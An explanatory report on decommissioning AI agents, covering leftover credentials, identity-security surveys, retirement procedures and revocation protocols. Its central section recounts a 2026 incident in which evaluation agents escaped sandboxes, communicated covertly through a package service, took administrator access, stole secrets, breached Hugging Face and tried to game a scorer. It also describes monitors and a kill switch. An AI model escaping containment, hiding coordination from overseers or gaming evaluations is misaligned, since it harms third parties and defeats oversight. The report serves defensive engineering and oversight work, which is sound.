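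The case appears to be illustrative, since Pan tells it as something that happens to "you", names no company and never claims that it took place. The details also don't quite fit together, because nobody recognizes the application's name at the start, but Pan later gives it as "meeting-summarizer-v2-prod", which would have been enough to answer the auditor's question. Pan also gives no data for the estimate that deleting an agent's code removes about a fifth of what the agent created. The mechanism is real, though, and many people could find an example in their own Google account, which lists the outside apps that still have access.

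### What deleting the code leaves behind

When someone lets an agent read a Google account, Google records the permission on its own servers and issues the agent a refresh token. The company running the agent usually keeps that token in a separate store for passwords and keys. Deleting the agent's code therefore leaves both the permission and the token in place.

Many companies list their servers and accounts in files that a tool such as Terraform reads, so the same tool can later remove everything it created. Pan points out that an agent gets much of its access after launch, and those additions don't appear in the files.

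Suppose the shop launches its refund agent with a process, a queue and a database account, all listed in the files. Two months later the agent creates a search index of past complaints. An employee then approves its access to a shared calendar, and a developer copies 300 customer conversations into a test file to investigate a bug. When the shop retires the agent, the tool removes the process, queue and database account but leaves the search index, calendar access and copied conversations.

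The copied conversations can cause trouble even if nobody misuses the leftover access. Under European data-protection law, customers can ask a company to erase their data. The shop might erase it from its main database but miss the test file, because nobody told the staff who handle these requests about the file.

Pan recommends giving each agent an ID and attaching it to every account, key, index and dataset when it is created. Retiring the agent then starts with a search for that ID. If a service doesn't support labels, the ID can go in the resource's name. Even one key without an ID makes the search incomplete, so Pan also recommends refusing to create any resource without one. A company that adopts this today will still have to search by hand for whatever its older agents left.

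### Idle credentials, ownerless agents and leftover runtimes

The conditions that vendors call "zombie agents" need different responses.

| Condition | Example | Main risk | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid credential that no program uses | The meeting summarizer's permission to read Google Workspace | Someone steals or reuses it, and nobody is watching for that | Revoke it |
| A running agent with no owner | A refund agent whose developer has left the shop | It makes mistakes that nobody notices, and nobody knows whether stopping it is safe | Find an owner, who decides whether to keep it |
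| A runtime still acting after a stop | The deleted Railway worker that kept corrupting manjitjohal's database | Damage continues while the operator believes it has ended | Cut off its access and end it |

The wrong response can do harm. Revoking an idle credential interrupts nothing, but revoking the credential of an ownerless agent may stop supplier payments that the shop depends on. If a leftover runtime is corrupting a database, the corruption will continue while someone spends a week looking for its owner.

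An operator can tell these conditions apart by checking when each service last accepted the credential. Recent use means a program or a person still has it. If the operator had already ordered a stop, recent use suggests that the stop failed or that somebody else has a copy of the credential.

It is harder to tell whether an agent is still needed when it hasn't run for a long time. AWS's customer guidance page *AGENTSUS03-BP04 Decommission unused agents and prevent agent sprawl* recommends recording when each agent last ran and asking its owner to review any that seem inactive. It warns that agents for tax season, quarterly reports and disaster recovery look idle most of the time but are essential when needed. The owner's answer therefore matters more than the date of the last run, so an agent without an owner is difficult to assess.

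Pan wants the owner to be a named person, because responsibility assigned to a team tends to disappear when the company reorganizes. But people also leave, so naming an owner and requiring that person's manager to appoint a successor would cover both cases.

Retiring old agents properly would not have prevented the Salesloft Drift thefts, because Drift was still in use. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, nevertheless presents them as an example of access that outlived its purpose.

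### What surveys found about inventories and revocation

The available surveys cover AI or machine credentials in general, not those of retired agents. Two figures from Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) seem relevant: 24 per cent of organizations take more than a day to rotate or revoke a credential after it may have leaked, and more than 16 per cent don't track new AI-related identities. The article adds that tokens can stay valid long after a company has disabled the agents that created them, but gives no figure for how often this happens.

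Both figures come from one survey, *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security*, which the alliance published on January 26, 2026. The alliance is a non-profit that promotes cloud-security practices. A non-human identity is an account or credential that a program uses. According to the press release, *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), the alliance ran the survey online in August and September 2025 and received 383 responses from IT and security professionals. Oasis Security, which sells software for managing these identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

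The 24 per cent figure covers organizations that take "more than 24 hours to rotate or revoke a credential after a potential exposure". A retired agent is usually less urgent than a possible leak, so companies probably take longer to revoke its credentials. The figure also combines rotation with revocation, so it doesn't show how soon the old credential stopped working.

The 16 per cent figure covers organizations that "do not track the creation of new AI-related identities". A company could track every new identity and still fail to remove old ones. "AI-related identities" is also a broad term, since most respondents counted service accounts, API keys and chatbots as AI identities.

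The survey's findings on policy and ownership are more relevant to retirement. Seventy-eight per cent of organizations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities, and 51 per cent counted a lack of clear ownership or accountability among their most significant problems. Only 14 per cent had fully automated the creation and removal of these identities, while 41 per cent had automated part of it and 27 per cent did it entirely by hand. These figures are respondents' own descriptions of their employers, and the survey's sponsor sells a remedy for these problems.

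An earlier survey of more than 800 respondents, which the alliance ran with Astrix Security, another vendor, found similar gaps. Cloud Security Alliance (2024) announced the results that September. According to Astrix Security's *The State of Non-Human Identity Security*, 19 per cent of organizations had automated the removal of API keys, and 38 per cent had little or no view of the outside vendors connected to their systems through OAuth apps, the kind of access that Pan's auditor found. The 19 per cent in 2024 and the 14 per cent in 2025 don't show a decline, because the questions were different.

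Counts of credentials don't depend on what people remember. Entro Security's *NHI Threats & Mitigation Part 3* reports that 40 per cent of the secrets the company identified were still valid but no longer in use. Aembit's *OWASP’s Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them* cites a finding by GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, that 64 per cent of secrets exposed as far back as 2022 still worked in early 2026. Both counts come from security vendors and cover all kinds of software, not only AI agents, but they suggest that many companies leave old credentials working even after a leak.

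A more precise claim, that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are no longer needed, has no visible basis. Kolhe attributes it to "OWASP's NHI7 report" but gives no sample or method, and Okta, where Kolhe works, repeats the sentence on its site with no further source. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and NHI7 is an entry in its ranking of risks. McDaniel reports in *OWASP Top 10 Non-Human Identity Risks for 2025* (2025) that the ranking puts improper offboarding, the failure to remove access that a program no longer needs, in first place.

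### Whether the product can stop one agent

A company can revoke an agent's access at the services it uses, but the company also needs a way to stop that agent without stopping the others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found documented stop controls for 20 of its 30 agents and none for four, and it places the other six in neither group. If a platform can only stop every agent or retract the deployment, retracting is the better way to retire an agent, because stopping every agent would interrupt those the company wants to keep.

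HubSpot Breeze, one of the four without a documented control, has agents that can start automatically when data changes. An agent like this can seem to have stopped when it's only waiting for the next change.

The index describes public documentation as of December 31, 2025. Its researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23 per cent responded, and four gave substantive comments. Some agents may therefore have a stop control that the researchers didn't find. A documented control may also fail. The entry for Claude Code records that the user can pause or stop the agent at any time, but Li and colleagues found that the agent's tool for stopping a task left the process running.

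Twelve of the 30 agents either had no usage monitoring or only notified users who reached a usage limit. Their owners would need other evidence that a retired agent had stopped, such as the logs of the services it used.

### A retirement procedure

Before retiring an agent, its owner needs to know who relies on it. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology-services company Concentrix recommends reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity, including its dealings with other agents. For a quarterly reporting agent, the review should cover at least a full quarter. The owner can then retire the agent in this order:

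1. Stop new work. The shop redirects customers' emails to an employee, tells other agents' owners to stop sending requests, and pauses any scheduled job that brings in work. If it skips this step, the queue may never empty.

2. Settle running work. The agent finishes the refunds that the shop has approved, or an employee takes them over. The agent still needs its credentials for this. If the shop revokes its database access after a payment but before the agent records it, an employee may see an unpaid refund and pay the customer again.

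3. Disable the remaining schedules. Some of them help to finish old work, such as a nightly job that retries failed refunds, so they have to stay on until the second step is complete. The shop then deletes every schedule, switches off the supervisor and ends the agent's processes.

4. Revoke access. The shop revokes the agent's keys and tokens at each service that issued them, then removes the agent's permissions and its registration as an application.

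5. Check the logs of the services that the agent used. After revocation, a leftover program that tries an old credential should leave a refused request in the log, if the service records refusals. The shop should also look for accepted requests, which may reveal a credential it missed. The check has to last longer than the longest interval between scheduled runs, because a monthly job won't appear in a week of logs.

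6. Keep records. Pan recommends recording the agent's ID, what the company removed, what it kept and why, and who approved the retirement. The shop should export the agent's activity logs before deleting any account that stores them, even though it completes the record last.

Pan's checklist groups tasks by type of resource and begins with revoking tokens. It works as an inventory, but a company that followed it in order could cut off an agent in the middle of a payment. If the agent is already causing harm, revoking first is worth that risk.

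Revocation can miss access that depends on a setting in another company's service. Will Pocknell of Insight, a technology company, gives IT Brew the example of an agent registered in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, that can also use Google Cloud because Google Cloud is set to accept Entra's tokens. The company retiring the agent has to remove that setting too. Shanti Greene of AnswerRocket, which sells AI software to businesses, uses an intermediary program that holds the keys and grants agents access on demand without showing them the keys. Removing an agent's permission in that program blocks its access to all the services behind it, provided the agent has no other keys.

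IT Brew's experts differ on how much to delete. Bourgault advises deactivating the agent but keeping its prompts, settings and reference material, so that the company can restore it quickly if something breaks. Pocknell describes cleaning up "almost as if the agent never existed". A company can mostly follow both approaches by deleting the credentials and schedules, which could let the agent act again, and archiving the files that only describe it. The archive shouldn't contain old keys, since the company can issue new ones if it needs the agent again.

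The record of what an agent did may matter long after the agent is retired. Frimpong argues in *AI Debris* (2026) that an AI system's errors can remain in an organization's data and routines after the system is withdrawn. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that about 26,000 families had been falsely accused. According to government reports in 2021, fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation.

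That algorithm wasn't an agent, but the refund agent could cause the same kind of harm on a smaller scale by marking honest customers as suspected fraudsters. The marks would stay in the order database after the agent was retired, and an employee might refuse a customer's next claim because of one. The shop could use the agent's activity logs to find and correct the marks. Those logs also contain customer data, so they need an owner and a deletion date.

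## OpenAI's July 2026 incident: credentials revoked, evaluations restarted

In July 2026, OpenAI revoked credentials that its test agents had been misusing, repaired the service involved, and restarted the tests. Within about a day, agents had regained access to the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident differs from a retirement, in which a company doesn't intend to start the agent again.

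OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. A blog post from the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), summarizes the report and adds some details. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the research group Redwood Research released an independent review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The reviewers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents behaved. Their review covers June 26 to July 13, ending six days before OpenAI began stopping runs, so the account of how and when the runs stopped comes from OpenAI alone.

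OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an 898-task evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and could fetch software packages from a service OpenAI hosted internally. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out safeguards that its public products have. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model that OpenAI sells, also took part.

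### The first response

In May, agents began leaving notes for one another in the package service, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through the service and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

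The agents' traffic overloaded the service, which went down late on July 4. While restoring it on July 5, staff found an administrator account and programs that nobody at OpenAI had authorized, and opened a security incident. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Many research jobs had shared one credential, which staff removed from new jobs. They also blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access. A rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, about five and a half hours after staff opened the incident, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

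An agent reached an outside website at 00:06 UTC on July 8, and the agents had a new message board by that afternoon.

The repair dealt with what staff had found, a vulnerable service and an exposed credential. It may well have held, because the agents got out through a separate flaw that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer had known about. Revoking the credentials did not prevent a new message board, since the rebuilt service still accepted some requests that carried no credential at all. (Rotation has a similar limit when a program has another way in.)

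The restart on July 7 gave the agents the same evaluation, so they also had the same reason as before to look for a way out. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up. When they couldn't solve a task, some looked for the answer elsewhere.

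Rebuilding the service erased the old messages but couldn't change what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. It later found in a review that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. Such habits are stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which every new instance uses. An agent that started on July 8 without the old notes or credentials could still be inclined to look for both.

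Having an answer would not necessarily have stopped the agents either. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. According to OpenAI, many kept going because they mistakenly believed the scorer also checked how they had obtained the answer.

At 12:56 UTC on July 6, before the restart, the rebuilt service blocked three requests to outside addresses. These may have been a warning, but OpenAI doesn't say what sent them or whether anyone noticed them at the time.

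### What the responders did not know

The leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the board, along with cases of forbidden internet access, but that observation had not reached the leaders.

The June 27 alert makes this harder to explain, because the on-call responders had identified the message board themselves. OpenAI doesn't say why the leaders still lacked that information eight days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The advice to let the June run continue was probably easier to defend at the time, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce suspicious traffic, and tracing an alert to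 such a test could make the alert seem explained.

With the earlier observations, the leaders would have had good reason to delay the restart. Fixing a fault in a package service should end an outage caused by that fault, but if the cause is a group of agents searching for ways out, they will probably find the next fault too.

The technical report doesn't identify who approved the restart or what that person had to check first. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests its earlier rules were unclear.

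### From the July 19 alert to the last known copy

Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, ending the intrusion into its systems, according to a blog post by Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Agents were still active inside OpenAI's network at the time.

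At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to the package service. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. OpenAI writes that it stopped them "shortly after investigating the initial alert", which would mean the investigation took most of that time. Between the alert and the first stops, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for the monitoring tool. One agent created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders deleted it at 00:55 on July 20, more than seven hours after they had begun stopping runs.

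Some of the July 19 activity came from agents running a different research model. They found material that earlier agents had left in the package service, including a key for issuing new administrator credentials. As long as the key worked, the agents could have replaced a revoked credential by issuing another.

The shutdown then took ten days. The last three rows of the table include the term "checkpoint", which means a saved version of a model's weights that staff can load and run.

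| Date | What OpenAI stopped or removed | What could still act |
|---|---|---|
| July 19, from 17:37 UTC | Active ExploitGym runs | Runs that responders had not yet stopped; new launches; the account created at 16:48 |
| July 20 | New ExploitGym launches; 22 administrator accounts and six groups of containers that agents had created; 311 storage areas used for messages; outbound network access for research sandboxes | Other jobs using the same family of research models |
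| July 23 | All jobs using that family, according to reports at the time; access to the weights | An overlooked checkpoint |
| July 25 | All training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it | The same checkpoint |
| July 29 | The checkpoint | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |

OpenAI describes the checkpoint as "low-traffic", which would have made it easy to miss. The company doesn't say that the checkpoint did any harm, but it was still available six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down. Similarly, the hosting customers' containers still existed after their entries had disappeared from a dashboard. OpenAI doesn't explain what was left to stop on July 25 if every job had ended by July 23. The later order may have covered derived models that the first one did not.

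Responders found the runs by tracing the alert to ExploitGym, then disabled that evaluation across the research environment. This was sensible because, by Greenblatt's count, about 1,200 agents had used the message board between July 7 and July 13, and finding them individually would have been slow. Disabling the evaluation could not stop jobs that used the same models for other purposes. The technical report does not give the number of active runs on July 19 or the time the last one ended.

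Revoking the credentials required several companies. OpenAI could delete accounts on its own package service, but only Hugging Face could replace Hugging Face credentials. Responders found some of these on July 20 among files the agents had stored at a third company, and Hugging Face had already rotated two of them when OpenAI made contact. That overlap helped the companies recognize that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. The technical report doesn't say whether anyone revoked the agents' credential for the third company, or when OpenAI replaced the 956 secrets.

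OpenAI also quarantined the research model's weights. It moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began "rekeying" them, which presumably means encrypting them with new keys. The company gives no reason, but the most likely one is that anyone with access to a checkpoint could have started the model again, and the new instances would have behaved the same way. OpenAI may also have worried that agents would copy the weights, since they had gained administrator access to a research cluster, but it reports no attempt to do so.

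### Time to detect, to decide and to stop

The agents regained internet access on July 8, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them came eleven and a half days later. Stopping them faster after the alert would not have shortened that delay.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post from August 18, first described the company's new targets. Automated monitors now examine a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after they find something concerning. If a critical security violation seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

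On June 27, the on-call responders confirmed that the agents were misusing the package service but let the run continue. Under the new rule, that confirmation would have been grounds for a pause, assuming the monitors had treated the alert as severe.

The first 30 minutes start when a monitor flags the activity, so the target does not limit how long agents can act unnoticed. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident and tested them on records of the same incident, so they may do less well on a new one. Monitoring also adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

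In September, with the new arrangements in place, an agent in training got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*, OpenAI's teams received an alert within 15 minutes but took two and a half hours to cut off the run. Detection was much faster than in July, but stopping the run still took far longer than the August rule would suggest.

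OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on October 1 with the models disconnected from the internet. In July, by contrast, OpenAI had restarted its evaluations with a repaired version of the service that agents had used to escape.

| Episode or rule | Time to detect | Time to decide | Time to stop |
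|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 11.5 days from regained internet access to the alert | 5 hours 34 minutes until responders began stopping runs | Not published for the last run |
| August targets | Alert within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces the activity | Up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm | No figure |
| September 2026 | 15 minutes | Included in the 2.5 hours to cut off the run | Included in the same 2.5 hours |
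| Control Room, November 2026 | Depends on separate monitors | Depends on staff, or on a monitor in severe cases | At most 35 seconds after the decision |

### How Control Room stops a model

Powerful AI systems run across many computers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains, so a company can't stop one by switching off a single machine. OpenAI's *Control Room*, posted on November 9, describes the company's answer, a central service that tracks research jobs and can cut off any job's access to the models.

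*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room authorizes and stops jobs. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests an ID from Control Room and then sends that ID with every request for model output. Before answering, the inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once someone stops the job, Control Room refuses every further request with that ID. Any job that uses a model as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run.

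The check doesn't depend on the researcher's own code, which changes often and may contain bugs. OpenAI has only a few inference engines, so it is easier to put a reliable check in them than in every experiment. Control Room sits between the agent and its model, while Khan's SoundGate uses a similar check between the agent and its tools.

The delay lasts at most 35 seconds from when Control Room receives the order to stop. It exists because the system stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests, much as some services reuse an issuer's answer about a token. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Clubic reports that, in severe cases, OpenAI lets a monitoring model order the stop without waiting for a person, which also removes most of the time spent deciding.

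If Control Room fails, the engines reject all research requests until it is restored. At launch, this rule covered research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days. OpenAI also continuously searches its infrastructure for engines running without Control Room. This search might have found the overlooked July checkpoint sooner if the checkpoint had been running outside Control Room.

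Stopping a single job would not have been enough in July, because agents in separate runs were sharing discoveries and credentials. The August technical report promised tools to halt work by type of job, agent or evaluation. Raj describes a stop order as applying to one job ID, so responders would need a quick way to find every related ID.

### What continues after the output stops

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a research process may keep running after Control Room has cut off its model. The cutoff would not affect a script the model had already written, such as the loop that may have trashed Yue's email.

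The July agents left several things that would have outlasted their access to a model. One was a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. The agents had also replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's package service, so a test machine that fetched it later would have run their version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. The administrator accounts and stolen credentials would also have stayed valid.

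Cutting off the model first should make all of these easier to remove, because no agent can create another account while responders work.

No independent body has published a test of Control Room. According to CIOL, OpenAI has released no figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many stops followed false alarms.

### How far this applies to deployed products

OpenAI ran the July evaluations without the safety filters, standard instructions and action reviews that its products use. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's production software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI measured this itself, on one evaluation, but the result is a good reason not to treat the July behavior as typical of a customer's agent.

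OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also describes failures that staff saw during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The earlier evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI responded by pausing access, adding monitoring and giving users more control before it restored limited access. The company doesn't suggest that the failures matched the July incident in scale.

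The response failures depend less on the missing safeguards, because any company can restart an agent after fixing only the fault it noticed, or declare a shutdown complete while overlooking a copy. If the shop's refund agent had been paying people twice because of its instructions, it would keep doing so after a restart with a new payment key.

Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or the interface that businesses use to build agents on OpenAI's models. OpenAI says it has separate systems for taking down models it offers to the public. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for developers, describes monitoring that can stop a conversation when it finds a potential problem. The monitoring doesn't hold each action until its review is finished, so a harmful action may take effect before the conversation stops. The page also warns that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

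OpenAI controls both the models and the machines in its research environment, but usually only the model in a customer's agent. The shop would therefore still have to stop the refund agent's other parts itself.

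## A proposal for proving that a stopped agent can no longer act

After a shop stops every part of the refund agent that it controls, some of the agent's work may still be waiting at other companies. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang, September 2026) describes such a case. An operator cancels an agent's task and receives an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's token, and confirms that its process has ended. But before the stop, the agent had made a reservation with a provider and queued a message about it. A remote worker then picks up the message and completes the reservation.

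The operator's three observations are all correct, but none of them covers the message, which the queue had already accepted.

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for proving that a withdrawn authorization can no longer cause any action, a state they call root-scoped quiescence. The "root" is the original authorization from which an agent's other permissions derive, such as a manager's approval for the agent to issue refunds. So far the protocol consists of a design and a small test program. Using it would require changing every service through which the agent acts.

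### Why a cancellation is only a request

Two widely used standards let the receiving side decide whether a cancelled task stops. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and its first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the version released on July 28, sets out MCP's current rules for cancelling ordinary requests. An agent's software cancels a request by closing the connection it is waiting on or, for a tool on the same machine, by sending a notice. The tool's server should then stop, but it may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognize the request, has already finished, or can't cancel that work. The agent's software should ignore any answer that arrives later, so if the shop cancels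 a refund too late, its software may discard the message confirming the payment.

Longer jobs use an extension called Tasks. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July that the new version had moved Tasks out of the core rules. Model Context Protocol's *2663 tasks extension*, the proposal for the move, explains that this gives the feature time to change before it returns to the core. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a server must acknowledge a cancellation but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". After the acknowledgement, the task may still appear as working and may end as completed.

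The same rules let the agent's software delete its record of a task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. An operator who wants evidence that the task has stopped should keep its ID and keep checking its status until the server returns a final one.

A2A works in much the same way. pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, a page for developers using one A2A library, says the server will attempt to cancel a task but success "is not guaranteed". The A2A specification includes an error for tasks whose state doesn't allow cancellation. Google Cloud's *Method* page says that in Google's version, the caller should expect no more updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation. But the caller would also receive no updates if the agent kept working without reporting. A2A also doesn't let the caller look inside the remote agent because, as the Agentic AI Foundation notes, the standard doesn't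 describe what an agent calls within its own process.

These rules are reasonable because a payment service can't always halt a payment it has already sent. Zhu and Wang accept a cancellation response as evidence about one task and look for separate evidence about anything the task started elsewhere.

### One withdrawal and two providers

In an invented example, Ana runs customer support at the shop and has authorized the refund agent. The agent sends approved refunds to a workflow company, whose worker programs check them and pass them to the payment service. Ana withdraws her authorization at 10:00:00, when three refunds are unfinished:

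- The payment service accepted a $60 refund for a lamp at 9:59:50 but hasn't paid the customer yet.
- The workflow company sent a $40 refund for a kettle at 9:59:58, and it hasn't reached the payment service.
- A $25 refund for a toaster is still in the workflow company's queue.

The protocol first marks the current version of Ana's authorization as retired in a ledger, a permanent record that both providers trust. The same entry fixes the list of services that the proof has to cover and the list of messages already on their way between providers, which contains only the kettle refund. The ledger also moves to the next version number, but that version gives nobody any permission until Ana makes a new grant.

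From this point, the ledger blocks any attempt to create, pass on or enlarge a permission under the retired version. The refund agent can't start another sub-agent with Ana's authority, and the workflow company can't register a new message to the payment service, so the toaster refund stays in its queue. In effect, providers have to register each hand-off before the ledger closes the list. This is a substantial demand because ordinary queues don't register hand-offs this way.

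Retiring the authorization doesn't stop work already using it. The payment service hasn't yet received notice that the authorization was retired, so it would still accept the kettle refund if the request arrived now. The protocol has to identify all work that uses Ana's authorization, including tasks, credentials, schedules, reservations and queued messages.

Each provider then confirms the ledger entry and installs a fence that rejects any further request under the retired version. Suppose the workflow company does this at 10:00:01 and cancels the toaster refund. The payment service installs its fence at 10:00:04, so it rejects the kettle refund that arrives at 10:00:06.

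The lamp refund is different because the payment service accepted it before installing the fence. The service has to issue a signed receipt that identifies the refund, the authorization it used, and its place in the service's log. If the kettle refund had arrived at 10:00:03, three seconds after Ana's withdrawal but before the fence was installed, the service would have accepted it too and issued a second receipt. Installing the fence faster shortens the gap between withdrawal and fence but can't remove it.

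The times in this example are only for the reader. Clocks at different providers may disagree, so the protocol never compares times across providers. Each service only has to establish the order of events in its own log. Formally, if service *p* accepted an action *k* under the retired authorization, *k* must come before *p*'s fence in *p*'s log.

### Why two empty queues are not enough

The providers also have to account for messages in transit between them. At 10:00:02, the workflow company finds its outgoing queue empty because the $40 kettle refund left four seconds earlier. At the same moment, the payment service finds its incoming queue empty because the refund hasn't arrived. Both providers correctly report empty queues while the refund is still in transit.

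The protocol avoids this mistake by comparing individual messages. Each message has a unique ID, and three lists must match exactly:

messages sent = messages on the ledger's fixed list = messages with a final acknowledgement

A final acknowledgement must record that the receiver accepted the message and has accounted for the resulting work, that the receiver's fence rejected the message, or that the message expired under a deadline the receiver enforces. In the example, the payment service records that it rejected the kettle refund, so all three lists contain only that refund.

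Comparing totals would be less reliable. If two refunds were in transit and one got lost while the other arrived twice, the sender and receiver would both count two.

Zhu and Wang take this idea from older research on how to tell when a computation spread across several machines has finished. Their problem differs because they track a single authorization. A monthly schedule may still be able to act for Ana when every process is idle, and a worker may be busy with tasks unrelated to her.

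### Combining the reports into a verdict

Each provider signs a report giving the position of its fence, any work still open under Ana's authorization, the messages it sent or received, and anything it couldn't determine. The report covers events up to a stated point in the provider's log, so a provider can't sign first and collect the evidence later. A separate program checks that all the reports concern the same withdrawal and cover every service on the ledger's list. Arrival order and duplicate reports don't affect the result. If one provider submits two contradictory reports, the program keeps the conflict on record and can't return a positive verdict.

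| What the reports contain | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A receipt for the lamp refund, rejection of the kettle refund and cancellation of the toaster refund | Quiescent | Every refund has a known outcome, and both fences are in place |
| The toaster refund still open at the workflow company | Not quiescent | Work under Ana's authorization remains |
| No report from the payment service, with the toaster refund cancelled | Indeterminate | Nobody knows what happened to the kettle refund |
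| No report from the payment service, with the toaster refund still open | Not quiescent | Known open work outweighs the missing evidence |

Time alone never improves a verdict. If the payment service stays offline for a week and nothing else is known to be open, the result is still "indeterminate". An operator can treat that result as grounds for further action, such as revoking more credentials, but not as evidence that the agent has stopped.

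A verdict of "quiescent" means only that the listed services will accept nothing further under Ana's old authorization and have accounted for what they accepted earlier. The agent's processes may still be running, and the payment service will still pay the $60 for the lamp, because it accepted that refund before its fence.

### A sub-agent that works for two people

Suppose the refund agent shares a courier agent with Ben, who runs the warehouse. Ana withdraws her authorization, but Ben doesn't. Stopping the courier agent would interrupt Ben's deliveries, but leaving it running could let it finish Ana's tasks under Ben's authorization.

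*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding which agents should lose their authority. The paper represents agents as nodes in a graph and each delegation as an arrow from one agent to another. An agent has authority if at least one path of valid arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point, called a root.

The shop's graph has four nodes: the shop itself (S), Ana's refund agent (A), Ben's warehouse agent (B) and the courier agent (C). The arrows are S → A, S → B, A → C and B → C. If someone withdraws a delegation *e* from a graph *G*, the agents that lose authority are:

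reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

Here reach(*G*) is the set of nodes that have a path from the root, and the backslash means "without". To apply the rule, the operator lists every node that had authority before the withdrawal and crosses off those that still have it afterwards. The nodes left on the list lose their authority. A simpler method revokes the whole subtree, meaning the agent at the end of the withdrawn arrow and everything below it.

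| Withdrawn delegation | Nodes with a path afterwards | Loses authority under VERA | Loses authority under subtree revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → C | S, A, B, C | Nobody | C |
| S → A | S, B, C | A | A and C |
| A → C and B → C together | S, A, B | C | C |

A program can get the last row wrong by checking each withdrawal separately against the original graph. C then always has another path, so the program revokes nothing. It has to remove both arrows before checking, or update the graph after the first withdrawal.

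Revocation can also reach too few agents. If the courier agent had delegated work to a second agent at another company, the second agent should lose its authority when the courier agent does. A shop that follows only the delegations in its own records would miss the second agent.

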